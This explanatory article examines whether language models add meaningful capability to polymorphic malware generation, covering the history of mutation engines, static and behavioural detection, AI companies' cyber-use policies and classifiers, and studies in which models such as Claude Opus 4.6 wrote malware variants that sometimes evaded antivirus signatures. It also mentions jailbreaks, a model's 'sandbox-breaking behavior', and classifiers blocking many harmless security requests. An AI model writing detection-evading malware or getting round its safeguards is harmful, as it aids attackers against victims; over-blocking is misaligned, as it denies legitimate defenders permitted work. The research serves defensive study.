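# Polymorphic malware generation by language models: what counts as a meaningful capability and how red teams test for it

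## What does polymorphism mean in malware, and how is changing code detected?

Polymorphic malware is malicious software whose copies look different from one another but do the same thing. The technique dates from 1990 and is used to evade security tools that recognise harmful programs by their appearance. For most of its history, a purpose-built component that the malware's author wrote or borrowed produced the variation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are another possible source, since a model that can write a program once can often write it again in a different form. Security researchers and AI companies want to know whether this gives attackers anything useful, and red teams, people authorised to test a system by acting as adversaries, try to find out. The answer depends a good deal on what attackers could already do without a model and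 how defenders had already learned to counter it.

### Signatures

In its simplest form, an antivirus scanner recognises known malware using a list of fixed patterns called signatures. The strictest kind of signature covers a whole file. The scanner runs the file's contents through a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of characters, and looks for the result in a list of hashes of known malicious files. Identical files always give the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, a 2017 study by Li, Roundy and colleagues of programs on 100 million computers, counts files this way, so two programs that differ by one bit are two files even if they work identically.

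Scanners still use hashes because exact matching almost never flags a harmless file, but it misses any altered copy. Many signatures therefore cover only part of a file. An analyst finds a stretch of code that appears in every known copy of a malicious program and, ideally, in nothing else, and the scanner searches for that stretch. Changes elsewhere in the file don't affect the match. Both methods are forms of static detection, which means judging a file by its contents without running it.

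Any computation can be written in more than one way, which gives static detection a weakness that no choice of pattern entirely removes. The expressions 3+1 and 6-2 both give 4, but a processor follows different instructions for each, and a pattern that matches one set of instructions will not match the other. A whole program contains many such choices, so its code can change from end to end while it still opens the same files and contacts the same server.

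### Encrypted, oligomorphic, polymorphic and metamorphic code

The classic terms come from the study of viruses, programs that copy themselves into other files, because a virus's code could change with each new infection. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a white paper by Ször and Ferrie from the security company Symantec, describes four stages.

An *encrypted* virus scrambles its main part, the body, so that scanners can't recognize its code. Scrambled code cannot run, so the virus also carries a small readable routine, the decryptor, that restores the body first. Cascade, one of the first encrypted viruses for DOS (the operating system of early personal computers), had the same decryptor in every copy, so scanners could search for that instead.

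An *oligomorphic* virus changes its decryptor too, but only among a limited number of forms. Win95/Memorial, a virus for Windows 95, could build 96 different decryptors. A scanner could in principle hold a pattern for each one, but most products instead decrypted the body and searched that, because the decrypted body was the same in every copy. Ször and Ferrie found that some products still missed copies of Memorial, which they attributed to analysts not having studied the virus closely enough.

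A *polymorphic* virus, in the strict sense, can produce an effectively endless number of different decryptors and can also change its encryption method. Its body is still the same in every copy once decrypted.

A *metamorphic* virus has no constant body. It rewrites its whole code in each generation and needs no decryptor. Ször and Ferrie distinguish it from a polymorphic virus by comparing memory snapshots of running copies. A polymorphic virus decrypts its body in memory at some point, and snapshots of two copies at that point would match. Copies of a complex metamorphic virus never match in memory, and they also differ on disk.

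Current usage is looser. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit maintains and last revised in May 2026, treats polymorphic, metamorphic and mutating code all as software that turns into a different version of itself with each run but still achieves the same purpose. Recent papers on AI extend the word further, to the differences among programs that a language model writes to the same specification. Those programs may share no code, which makes them less alike than the copies of a strictly polymorphic virus. But none of them has to be able to change itself, so a report of "AI-generated polymorphic malware" can describe a set of static programs.

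### From the 1260 virus to the Virut botnet

Mark Washburn wrote the first known polymorphic virus, 1260, in 1990, by adding a cipher and a randomised decryptor to an older virus whose code was already in print. The more important step came around 1992, when a virus writer known as Dark Avenger produced the Mutation Engine, a component that supplied the variation for other viruses. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some of the files that such viruses had infected, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a few missed files matter because they can go on infecting others. If the user replaces only the infected files that the scanner catches, copies it misses can eventually fill the machine, and the scanner will report no infection.

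Another engine, SMEG, led to a prison sentence for Christopher Pile, an unemployed programmer from Plymouth, England, who called himself the Black Baron. SMEG stood for Simulated Metamorphic Encryption Generator, though by the definitions above it was polymorphic. Pile also wrote two viruses that used it, Pathogen and Queeg. Bates, the prosecution's expert witness, describes the case in *Regina v Christopher Pile* (1996). He took apart more than sixty infected specimens and thought the viruses themselves relatively simple. Without the engine, scanners would have identified them easily. Peter Victor reported in the *Independent* that the viruses had cost one company £500,000.

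In November 1995 Pile received 18 months, the first British prison sentence for writing and distributing viruses. Ten charges of unauthorised access and modification accounted for six months in total, and a single charge of incitement, for distributing the engine, accounted for the other twelve. The judge considered the incitement more serious because the engine let other people produce polymorphic viruses indefinitely. So by the mid-1990s an attacker could already use someone else's tool to make an ordinary virus polymorphic, without the skill to build such a tool.

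Metamorphic code stayed rarer. Virus Bulletin (2001), a trade journal for antivirus researchers, described Zmist, a metamorphic virus by the Russian writer Z0mbie, as "extremely complex". Ször and Ferrie note that the metamorphic viruses of the DOS years never became a significant problem for users. In their account, even ordinary polymorphism favoured defenders, because a virus writer might waste weeks or months on a new polymorphic virus, often with so many bugs that it never spread, while a researcher might work out how to detect it in minutes or days.

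Virut, a polymorphic virus active from 2006, infected program files and enrolled each computer in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take instructions from an attacker's server. CERT Polska's *NASK shuts down dangerous Virut botnet domains* (2013) cites a Symantec estimate of 300,000 infected machines in late 2012. In January 2013 NASK, which runs Poland's internet domain registry, took over 23 of the domain names that Virut's operators used to spread and control it. By early February the total was 43, and about 270,000 internet addresses a day were connecting to CERT Polska's server instead of the operators', according to CERT Polska's *Virut botnet report* (2013). The takeover did not require anyone to recognise an infected file, because each machine had to contact a server for instructions and the servers' names did not vary with the virus's code.

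### How defenders answered

The obvious way to detect changing code is to search for the parts that stay the same. Polymorphic engines were often less random than their writers intended, and Ször and Ferrie report that a single search pattern, with gaps for the variable parts, was sometimes enough to catch every copy.

When no such pattern exists, a scanner can run the suspect code in isolation, using either an emulator, which imitates a computer's processor in software, or a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a program can run without touching anything of value. When the decryptor runs, it exposes the constant body, which the scanner checks against an ordinary signature. This works however the decryptor's code has been varied. Malware authors tried to obstruct emulators, but by the time Ször and Ferrie wrote, most products could handle polymorphic viruses relatively easily, and people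 in the trade found them boring. Metamorphic code was harder to detect because running it exposes no constant body, so a scanner needs a purpose-written procedure to recognise it even in memory.

Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does when it runs, rather than by what its code looks like. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, has to alter those files. A password stealer has to read passwords and send them somewhere. Rewritten versions of the same malware still have to do these things. OpenText's *Cybersecurity Threat Report* (2025) lists the kinds of evidence that security products collect: which processes a program starts, which network connections it opens, and what it changes in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. MITRE recommends behaviour-based methods over matching known indicators. These methods have drawbacks. The program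 has to start before its behaviour can be judged, and harmless software does many of the same things (a backup tool also reads every file on the disk). Versions with the same purpose can also differ in some of what they do. But to change the program's behaviour, an attacker has to redesign it rather than just reword its code.

Commercial products combine these methods. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes a case from April 2017 in which a Windows user downloaded a new variant of the Spora ransomware from a compromised website. The antivirus program on the computer had no signature for the file but flagged it as suspicious, kept it from running and queried Microsoft's servers, which requested a copy. A machine-learning classifier on the servers, a program trained on examples to tell kinds of file apart, estimated a more than 95% chance that the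 file was malicious. The servers generated a signature, and the user's computer quarantined the file eight seconds after the first query.

Microsoft chose this example, so it doesn't show how often detection goes this well. Microsoft points out that the new signature then protected all its other customers from the file, but by the company's own count, about 96% of the malware files it blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. A new signature for such a file protects no one else, so detection has to rely on methods that can judge a file nobody has seen before.

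One such method is to compare a new file with known malware. Analysts sort malware into families, groups of files that share the same malicious behaviour. Polymorphism makes files of one family look like many different files. The *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018), a paper about a large public dataset of malware, gives this as a main reason why Microsoft had tens of millions of items to evaluate each day. A tool that can group these files by family leaves analysts with far less to do.

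The largest test of this idea is *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), which analysed a year of VirusTotal reports covering 235 million files. VirusTotal is a service that scans any file a user submits with up to 70 antivirus engines, and in late 2021 it was receiving about a million new files a day. Besides exact hashes, its reports contain two looser kinds of fingerprint. A fuzzy hash changes only a little when the file changes a little, so software can use it to measure how similar two files are. A structural hash summarises how a program is put together, for instance its sections and the outside functions it calls, and ignores much of the rest. VirusTotal had computed a structural hash for 220 million of the files, and although every file had a different exact hash, there were only 17.4 million different structural hashes among them.

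Grouping by structural hash is fast (the whole year's files took about 15 hours), and most of its mistakes are harmless. On a reference set of about 9,900 Windows malware files from 52 known families, van Liebergen and colleagues measured a precision of 98.8%, meaning that files in the same group nearly always belonged to the same family. Recall, the degree to which a family's files end up together, was only 12.8%, with the 52 families split into 900 groups. An analyst can still learn about a whole group by examining one file, and has 900 groups to examine instead of 9,900 files.

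The groups also revealed likely malware that every engine had missed. In one group of 13,172 Android apps, only five had no detections, which makes those five worth a second look. Across the whole collection, the researchers found 190,000 files that no engine had flagged but that belonged to groups where at least half the members had several detections. They call these files likely malicious, and the method supports little more than that because they did not examine each file.

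Li and colleagues tried the harder case of files that appear on exactly one machine. They trained a classifier on static features alone, without trying to undo the obfuscation, and it caught 92% of malicious files with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. At these rates, false alarms would still outnumber detections, because harmless one-machine files outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1 in their data. For every 100 malicious files there would be 8,000 harmless ones, resulting in 92 detections and 112 false alarms. They therefore first filter out files that are obviously harmless.

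### How common were unique files before language models?

Harmless files can appear on only one machine for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's .NET framework compiles programs separately on each computer, some vendors embed a licence key in every copy, and interrupted downloads leave fragments behind. Being unique is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious, although most malware files are unique. In three companies' data, the share was three quarters or more in every year for which they give a figure.

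| Year | Malware files seen on only one computer | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 75% | Li and colleagues |
| 2015 | 86% | Li and colleagues |
| 2017 | about 96% | Microsoft |
| 2019 | 86.2% | OpenText |
| 2022 | 87.5% | OpenText |
| 2024 | 86.5% | OpenText |

The rows come from companies that sell protection against the problem, and they do not form one continuous series because each company counts what its own customers' computers encounter. The OpenText figures are the most useful because they come from one company and cover the period from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to two years after it. They hardly changed, staying between 86.2% and 87.5%. In 2024 another 11.6% of variants appeared on a handful of machines and 1.7% on 11 to 100, so almost none appeared on more than 100.

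These are shares of files, and a file that appears once accounts for at most one infection. Li and colleagues also found that the variation was concentrated in a minority of families. Of 800 malware families they studied, 31% spread only as files seen on one machine and produced more than 80% of all such malware files, while 60% had no such files. Some of the variation had causes other than evading signatures. Malware writers often compress or encrypt their programs to hinder analysts, which can also make the files look different. One of the most variable families in the study, a remote-access tool, showed no sign of polymorphism; its files varied because it came in several modules and releases.

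Signatures also remain useful even though most malware files are unique, because a signature for part of a file can match thousands of files with different hashes. The security company WatchGuard reported in early 2026 that 23% of the malware it detected in 2025 had evaded signature-based detection, so signatures presumably stopped the rest. This figure excludes malware that WatchGuard failed to detect by any means. In the VirusTotal data, a labelling tool could assign 62% of new files to a family when they first appeared. That share is somewhat inflated because, for eleven of the twelve months, van Liebergen and colleagues collected only files that at least one engine had flagged.

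The share of files that are unique has been flat since 2019, but this does not show whether attackers have begun to use language models to vary their code. Nearly nine in ten files are already unique, so the share has little room to rise, and it would not change if an attacker replaced an old engine with a model. The data does show that attackers routinely produced files nobody had seen before well before language models could help.

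## Why is generating malware variants a different concern from ordinary coding help?

Much of a malicious program is ordinary software. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a data-stealing program and split the job into four parts: finding files, encrypting them, sending them over a network, and combining these into one working program. An online backup service does the same four things, so a model that can write backup software already has most of the skill it needs to write the data-stealing program. A company couldn't withhold that skill from attackers without withholding it from every programmer. AI companies therefore sort requests largely by what the code is for.

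### Three kinds of request

Some general code, such as a routine that encrypts a folder, is useful to attackers, but defenders and people who have never thought about security need it just as much. A model that writes it saves all of them some time. Refusing would inconvenience the legitimate users and barely slow an attacker, who can copy the routine from a public library.

A single malicious program differs from ordinary code because it is built to do harm. Someone who asks for a password stealer gets a tool that is ready to use, though it may work only until a security company obtains a copy and writes a signature for it. Defenders gain much less from such a program. Red teams need malicious programs to imitate attackers, and analysts learn by studying them, but analysts already have more real malware than they can read.

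Every variant of a password stealer steals the same passwords, but a supply of variants lets an attacker replace each copy that defenders learn to recognise, or send each victim a different file. A signature taken from one file may then not protect the other victims. Programmers have plenty of reasons to want the same routine written two ways, but there are few innocent reasons to want versions that security products don't recognise. Defenders have one, which is to test whether a detector recognises a whole malware family or only the copies it has already seen. Hortea and colleagues defend their study on similar grounds, but they needed 200 programs for it, whereas an attacker could keep using a new one for every victim.

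### How a model differs from a mutation engine

A mutation engine varies code by rules its author wrote in advance, so an analyst who reverse-engineers it can work out what the variants it produces have in common. Once the engine exists, producing another variant takes almost no effort.

A language model works from a description of what the program should do and writes a new implementation each time. An analyst therefore has no fixed rules to recover, though the programs may still share features that a scanner can search for. Hortea and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of the programs may be closer to metamorphic code. Metamorphic viruses were rare partly because their engines were so hard to write, and an attacker using a language model doesn't have to write one.

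The attacker gives up reliability in exchange. Correct rules preserve what a program does, but a model can introduce a mistake into any version, so each one needs testing. In the study, 79 of 100 programs generated with Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, needed no retries. That number fell to 63 when the researchers also told the model to make each program unlike the earlier ones. Seven small models that can run on a user's computer did far worse, even though they attempted only the first of the four parts. Five never produced a working version, and the best succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, about 5%.

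Hortea and colleagues conclude that attackers still need a leading commercial model, but their evidence is too limited to show this. The largest of the seven models they tested had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download models hundreds of times that size.

It also matters when the attacker uses the model. In the study's scenario, the attacker generates and privately tests all the versions before the attack, so the victim's computer receives a finished program that has no further contact with the model. A defender who examines the program may have no way to tell that a model wrote it.

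In runtime generation, the malware calls a model while running on the victim's computer, as with PROMPTFLUX, which Google has documented. It depends on a connection to somebody's model, much as Virut depended on its operators' servers. The model's provider can cut the connection, a network monitor may detect it, and the new code runs untested. If the attacker generates the code before the attack, the provider's main chance to intervene is when the attacker requests it.

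### Where Anthropic draws the line

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed policy on which requests it tries to block for Claude Fable 5, a model released to the public the month before. The model's classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and can stop the model from answering. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin. The policy divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

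| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware development, defence evasion, ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
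| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

A request for malware variants meant to escape detection would fall under two of the policy's prohibitions. The first covers developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware. The second, on defence evasion, covers bypassing antivirus software and disguising code. Both apply even though neither mentions polymorphism. The policy allows debugging ordinary software, such as a web shop, but not malware, such as a worm, even though the skill is the same. It treats malware reverse engineering, which means taking a malicious program apart to learn how it works, as benign, even though this takes detailed knowledge of malware.

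Anthropic says it prohibits this category of activities because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. This reasoning fits ransomware well but defence evasion less well, and the company concedes that defenders regularly use evasion and some of the other prohibited activities. It prohibits these anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

The purpose of a request is also hard to tell, since an attacker and a red team might type the same words. Anthropic's usage policy separately bans creating malware and bypassing security software without authorisation, but exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised. A classifier can't verify that authorisation from the conversation alone, so the company now relies partly on checking who is asking.

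In July, Anthropic let security professionals apply to unlock high-risk dual-use work, but not prohibited uses such as writing ransomware. By October the scheme had three tiers, described in Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers malware analysis and detection engineering and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers imitating real adversaries and developing offensive tools, and is open only to organisations. The third tier adds authorised tests of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques. The page lists several activities that remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, but it does not list writing malware.

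The tiers apply to the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, not to Fable. But in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so a verified red team can get help from that model that the public can't. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which vetted defenders can use to study malware and reverse engineer attacks.

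The classifiers don't follow the four categories exactly. In October Anthropic warned ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, though the July policy had called malware reverse engineering benign. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards equally robust. If they are, more than half of the older model's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary.

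### Is writing malware a separate skill?

Anthropic's categories classify uses, but evaluators have to decide which skills to test, and for them the case for separating malware from other code is weaker. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* is a taxonomy from Irregular, a company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In the April 2025 version, malware development shares a main heading with other security tools. Discovery evasion, the ability to avoid defensive products and practices, is under a separate heading, operational security.

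There is no separate entry for generating variants. The closest is a question under discovery evasion about altering attack code so that security products don't react to it. Another question is whether an operation can survive the discovery of one of its tools, which is roughly the purpose of having a supply of variants.

Irregular deliberately leaves out general coding ability. It accepts that coding skill probably correlates with cyber skill, but it sees no clear place to stop if correlated abilities count, since even English might qualify. It also thinks that its tests exercise coding indirectly and that the industry already evaluates coding enough. The same reasoning might exclude malware development, and Irregular acknowledges in a footnote that there is a case for dismissing it because it overlaps with general coding. The company keeps it because "from our experience it is distinct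 enough" to evaluate separately, but offers no data to support this.

Producing varied code overlaps heavily with ordinary coding. In half of the runs by Hortea and colleagues, the instructions described only what the program should do and never mentioned variety, but the model's versions still differed. Such variation is a by-product of generating code. Knowing what security products look for, and whether a given change would affect detection, is a more specialised skill, closer to what Irregular calls discovery evasion. Measuring only how much a model's programs differ would reveal little about that skill.

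### Was variation already cheap?

Even if the purpose is plainly malicious, the concern might be unfounded. Long before language models could help, attackers could borrow a polymorphic engine, and most malware files were already unique. Malware was also easy to get. *APT36*, a March 2026 report by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues from the security company Bitdefender, calls access to working malware source code trivial, since public collections hold thousands of samples. On this view, a model gives attackers a less reliable and more expensive way to do what they were already doing.

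The objection is right about price. Hortea and colleagues put the cost of a working program at $0.41, or $0.73 when the model had to make each one different. Those figures assume a discount for repeated text (at full list price they are $0.44 and $1.16), and they appear to leave out the model calls that tested the code. Even at the discounted prices, Virut's operators would have paid between $123,000 and $219,000 to cover their 300,000 infected machines, whereas Virut varied its own code for free. A spy with twenty targets would pay less than $15. The price matters mainly to attackers who infect computers in bulk, and they are probably the most likely to have a polymorphic engine already.

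The case for treating variant generation as a separate concern is stronger on skill and speed. Schipor and colleagues studied a campaign that they attribute, with medium confidence, to APT36, a Pakistan-based group that mainly targets the Indian government. The group had relied on ready-made attack tools but began producing its own with AI assistance, and new variants appeared daily. The researchers say that moving to an unfamiliar programming language used to take significant time and effort, and that AI removed most of that work.

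The results were often poor. One tool for stealing browser passwords still had a template placeholder where its server address should have been, so it couldn't have sent the passwords anywhere. Others broke down when their logic became moderately complex. The group kept older tools as a fallback, and people still did the hacking by hand. Schipor and colleagues think the aim was to exhaust defenders with volume, and most of the victims they identified had several different malicious programs on their computers at once. They don't report how often the tactic defeated detection, and they still consider a program's behaviour the most durable way to identify it.

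An attacker with crude tools can still be dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched a year of real AI-enabled attacks to the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. Based on the patterns they found, they question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk the attacker poses.

So the objection is stronger for some attackers than for others. Someone who only wants different-looking copies of an existing program gains little from a model, because a mutation engine can make them with fewer resources. But APT36's daily output included newly written programs, which a mutation engine doesn't produce, and a group with few skilled programmers could not easily have written them at that rate by hand.

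Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. Its criteria include capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The July policy illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would count as severe, but one that does the same today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

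By that standard, a jailbreak that produced only what an old mutation engine could would score at or near zero, even though classifiers are supposed to block the request that produced it. The two rules are compatible because someone grading a jailbreak has time to find out what other tools can do, while a classifier has to act during the conversation, with no information about what the user already has.

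## How much variation do language models produce, and does it defeat detection?

Hortea and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much a model's versions of one malicious program differ. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 100 versions from instructions that asked only for a working program and 100 from instructions that also asked for variety, then compared the two sets.

The researchers counted a version only if it worked. They ran each finished program in an isolated environment, with a stand-in for the attacker's server, and checked that the files arriving there matched the originals byte for byte. Broken code can look very different from working code, so counting it would have overstated how much the model could vary a working program.

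### How far apart are two programs?

Hortea and colleagues compare programs by their syntax trees, which show how the pieces of a program fit together and leave out details such as spacing. The tree for 3+1 has three nodes, with the plus sign at the top and the numbers 3 and 1 below it. *Faster Algorithms for Bounded Tree Edit Distance* (2021) gives the usual definition of the distance between two trees, which is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. An edit inserts a node, deletes a node or changes a node's label.

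Two long programs differ by more edits than two equally similar short ones, so Hortea and colleagues divide the number of edits by the number of nodes in the larger tree. A distance of 0 means the trees are identical, and 0.4 means 40 edits for every 100 nodes in the larger tree. *OpenClassGen* (2025), which describes a collection of ordinary Python code for research on language models, subtracts this distance from 1 to get a similarity score.

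Turning 3+1 into 6-2 takes three relabellings: the plus becomes a minus, the 3 becomes a 6 and the 1 becomes a 2. Each tree has three nodes, so the distance is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0, even though both expressions equal 4. Turning 3+1 into 3-1 changes the result from 4 to 2 but takes only one relabelling, so the distance is about 0.33, a third of the distance between the two expressions that equal 4.

Structural distance measures neither behaviour nor detectability. In a program of 1,000 nodes, changing one number gives a distance of only 0.001, but it also changes the file's hash, so an exact-match signature misses it. Two programs at a distance of 0.9 may still share a stretch of code that a scanner can search for.

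### How much did the programs vary?

Hortea and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of programs in each group of 100, separately for each of the four parts. The averages are below.

| Part of the program | Without a request for variety | With a request for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Combining the parts | 0.085 | 0.38 |

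For the first three rows, asking for variety made little difference. Without the request, converting one version into another already took between 24 and 38 edits per 100 nodes, and the request added at most five more. For the part that combines the others, the model wrote nearly the same code every time when it wasn't asked for variety, with no two versions more than 0.23 apart. The request raised the average distance more than fourfold.

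The request also removed most near-copies, which an average can hide. The two most similar encryption routines in that group were still 0.26 apart. Even without the request, new versions of the file-finding part were about as different from earlier ones late in the series as at the start, with the average distance drifting from 0.40 to 0.34. This result covers only 100 versions, so it does not support the word "infinite" in the paper's title.

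Requesting variety was also cheap, adding 32 cents to the cost of a working program at the discounted prices given earlier. The amount of text the model processed rose about fivefold, mostly because the instructions got longer, but the number of calls to the model rose by only about 6%. Hortea and colleagues did not estimate the cost of a working program that also escapes detection, which might be much higher.

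Hortea and colleagues had no comparison group, such as versions written by 100 human programmers or 100 outputs of an old mutation engine, so it is hard to say whether a distance of 0.38 is large.

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) compared the variety of solutions that models and people write for harmless code. They had 24 models solve 1,000 programming-contest problems 50 times each, then estimated how many different algorithms each set of solutions contained. The estimate averaged 14.27 for human solutions and 4.84 for the best model, about a third as many, although the models had submitted nearly twice as many solutions as the people. Methods designed to increase variety raised the best result to about 70% of the human level.

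Claude Opus 4.6 was not among the 24 models, and Jangra and Muresan count algorithms, while Hortea and colleagues count edits. A model can score well on edits by writing the same few algorithms in many different ways. When Hortea and colleagues read the programs Claude wrote without being asked for variety, they found that most followed one of a few general approaches.

### Do different-looking versions do the same thing?

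Hortea and colleagues also measured what they call semantic distance, which is meant to compare what programs do, regardless of how they are written. A second model, trained on code, converts each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Programs that the model treats as similar get nearby positions.

By this measure, the versions were close together. Average distances ranged from 0.025 to 0.17 without the request for variety and from 0.076 to 0.14 with it, where 0 means the same direction on the map. For two of the four parts, encrypting and sending, the request made the programs more different structurally but more alike semantically. The researchers conclude that the embedding model represents the versions as doing the same job.

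That conclusion relies on the embedding to separate what a program does from how it is written. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 embedding models for code, partly by rewriting programs without changing what they did and measuring how far their embeddings moved. The models mixed function with style. Those that kept more information about how a program was written tended to be worse at recognising programs with the same purpose, and the same rewrite could have very different effects on models that performed equally well at search. Some embeddings retain enough style to help identify a program's author. Claude wrote every version, so some of their closeness may come from its habits rather than their shared function.

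Running the programs is a more direct test. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the logic of code they were trained on by running the original function and the model's version on the same inputs and comparing the results. Comparing the text would have missed more than 90% of the matches they found. They also tried easier substitutes for running the code, including a tree edit distance and several embedding models. The best substitute, a language model acting as a judge, found only 68% of the true matches when set to wrongly flag 1% of non-matches.

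The best evidence that Claude's 200 programs did the same thing is that they all passed the end-to-end test. The embeddings add little evidence and may even mislead, as the smaller models' results show. The best small model's working versions of the file-finding part had an average structural distance of 0.45 and a semantic distance of 0.42, both higher than Claude's. Hortea and colleagues attribute these scores to broken code, such as stray prose in the middle of a file, which is hard to reconcile with the versions having passed the tests. Whatever the cause, a model that failed 95% of the time scored as the most diverse in the study.

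Programs that look different can still make the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 ordinary programming problems to test whether taking a majority vote among several versions' outputs would make software more reliable. Combining five versions raised reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the versions failed independently. Solutions from the same model were structurally very similar. Different models wrote more distinct code, but their solutions still failed on the same tests far more often than they would by chance.

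### Can software still group the versions?

Hortea and colleagues tested whether Claude's versions would be hard to sort into families, using an algorithm that groups similar programs and labels the rest as outliers. When Claude was asked for variety, the algorithm labelled between 88% and 93% of the versions as outliers for three of the four parts. Most versions of those parts would have looked unrelated to an analyst relying on the algorithm.

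The outlier percentages depend heavily on how close two programs must be to count as neighbours, and the researchers' procedure set this radius separately for each set of programs. For the part that sends files, the average distance between programs was almost the same with the request (0.26) as without it (0.24), but the share of outliers was 2% in one case and 81% in the other. Hortea and colleagues attribute the 2% to the versions forming two clear groups. However, the radius in that case was also seven times as large as in the other, and larger than the average distance between two programs, so it would have left few outliers anyway.

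Grouping by embedding gave nearly the opposite result. When the researchers asked for variety, all 100 versions fell into a single group for three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues present this as a weakness for defenders, because the embedding can no longer tell the variants apart, but a defender trying to recognise a family wants its members in one group. The grouping is useful for that purpose only if harmless programs, such as backup tools, fall outside it, and the study did not include any to check.

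### One signature was enough

Hortea and colleagues then looked for signatures by breaking each program into its smallest units, such as words and symbols, and searching for short sequences of units that appeared in as many versions as possible. In each half of the experiment, a single signature matched all 100 complete programs, because some elements stayed constant whether or not the instructions asked for variety.

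The separate parts were almost as easy to match, and three or fewer signatures covered all 100 versions of each. When the researchers asked for variety, every pair of encryption routines differed by at least 26 edits per 100 nodes, but two signatures still matched all the routines. They call this variation "wide but shallow".

This is good news for defenders, but the test made detection easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the signatures after seeing all 100 versions, whereas a defender has only the copies that have turned up so far and can't tell from a single copy which elements will recur in the next. Hortea and colleagues believe one captured copy would still be enough to write a rule for the whole family. They may be right, since an experienced analyst can often guess which parts of a program are likely to persist, but the researchers didn't test this. They could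 have done so by choosing signatures from the first five or ten versions and counting how many of the remaining ones these caught.

The other gap concerns false alarms. A signature that matches every malicious program is useless if it also matches thousands of harmless ones. The researchers excluded sequences made up entirely of the programming language's standard vocabulary, which should remove the signatures most likely to match harmless programs, but they report no test of the remaining signatures on ordinary software.

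### What happens to signatures that already exist?

In *Next-Gen metamorphism*, Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues (2026) compared variants from four families of commercial models (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini) with those from a traditional metamorphic engine. They checked both sets with YARA rules, a common format for malware signatures. The models' variants were structurally more diverse and escaped the rules more often. Rewritten versions of Alina, a real program that steals card data from shop tills, systematically evaded the signatures and still worked.

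The two studies can both be right. If the rules for Alina described the original program, as malware signatures normally do, a rewrite could remove whatever they matched. Hortea and colleagues instead fitted their signatures to the rewritten programs. A model may well produce a version that existing signatures miss but that a new signature catches, along with all the other variants. The attacker's gain then depends on how long defenders take to obtain some copies and distribute a new rule, which neither study measured.

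The comparison with a metamorphic engine is useful because it compares the model with a tool attackers could already use. But it covers only one engine, so it can't show that models outperform such engines in general.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) is a larger test against existing defences. It used a language model to rewrite parts of the source code of ten known malicious Windows programs, with a person repairing whatever would not compile. This produced 618 variants. The study examined whether security products detected the variants less often, whether the variants still did what the originals did, and how much human work they took.

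On detection, 449 of the variants (72.7%) did better than their originals on VirusTotal, meaning that a smaller share of its antivirus engines flagged them. A fall of any size counted. The average falls varied a good deal between programs:

- For the simplest program, the share of engines that detected the average variant dropped from 72% to 41%.
- For four others, it dropped by between 10 and 16 percentage points.
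- For Conti and Babuk, two well-known ransomware programs, it dropped by less than two points.

For all but the simplest of these seven programs, at least half the engines still detected the average variant. But a victim usually has only one antivirus product. VirusTotal uses about seventy engines, so when detection drops by 10 percentage points, about seven products no longer recognise the file, and their customers may be exposed.

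It is unclear how well these figures carry over to those customers' computers. VirusTotal cautions that its engines sometimes differ from the commercial versions because antivirus companies often configure them specially for the service, for instance with more aggressive rules or with signatures still in testing. That could make detection better on VirusTotal than in practice. But commercial products can also watch a program run, which could have the opposite effect. The researchers found a broadly similar pattern on a second scanning service, with drops of 8 to 13 points for four of the programs.

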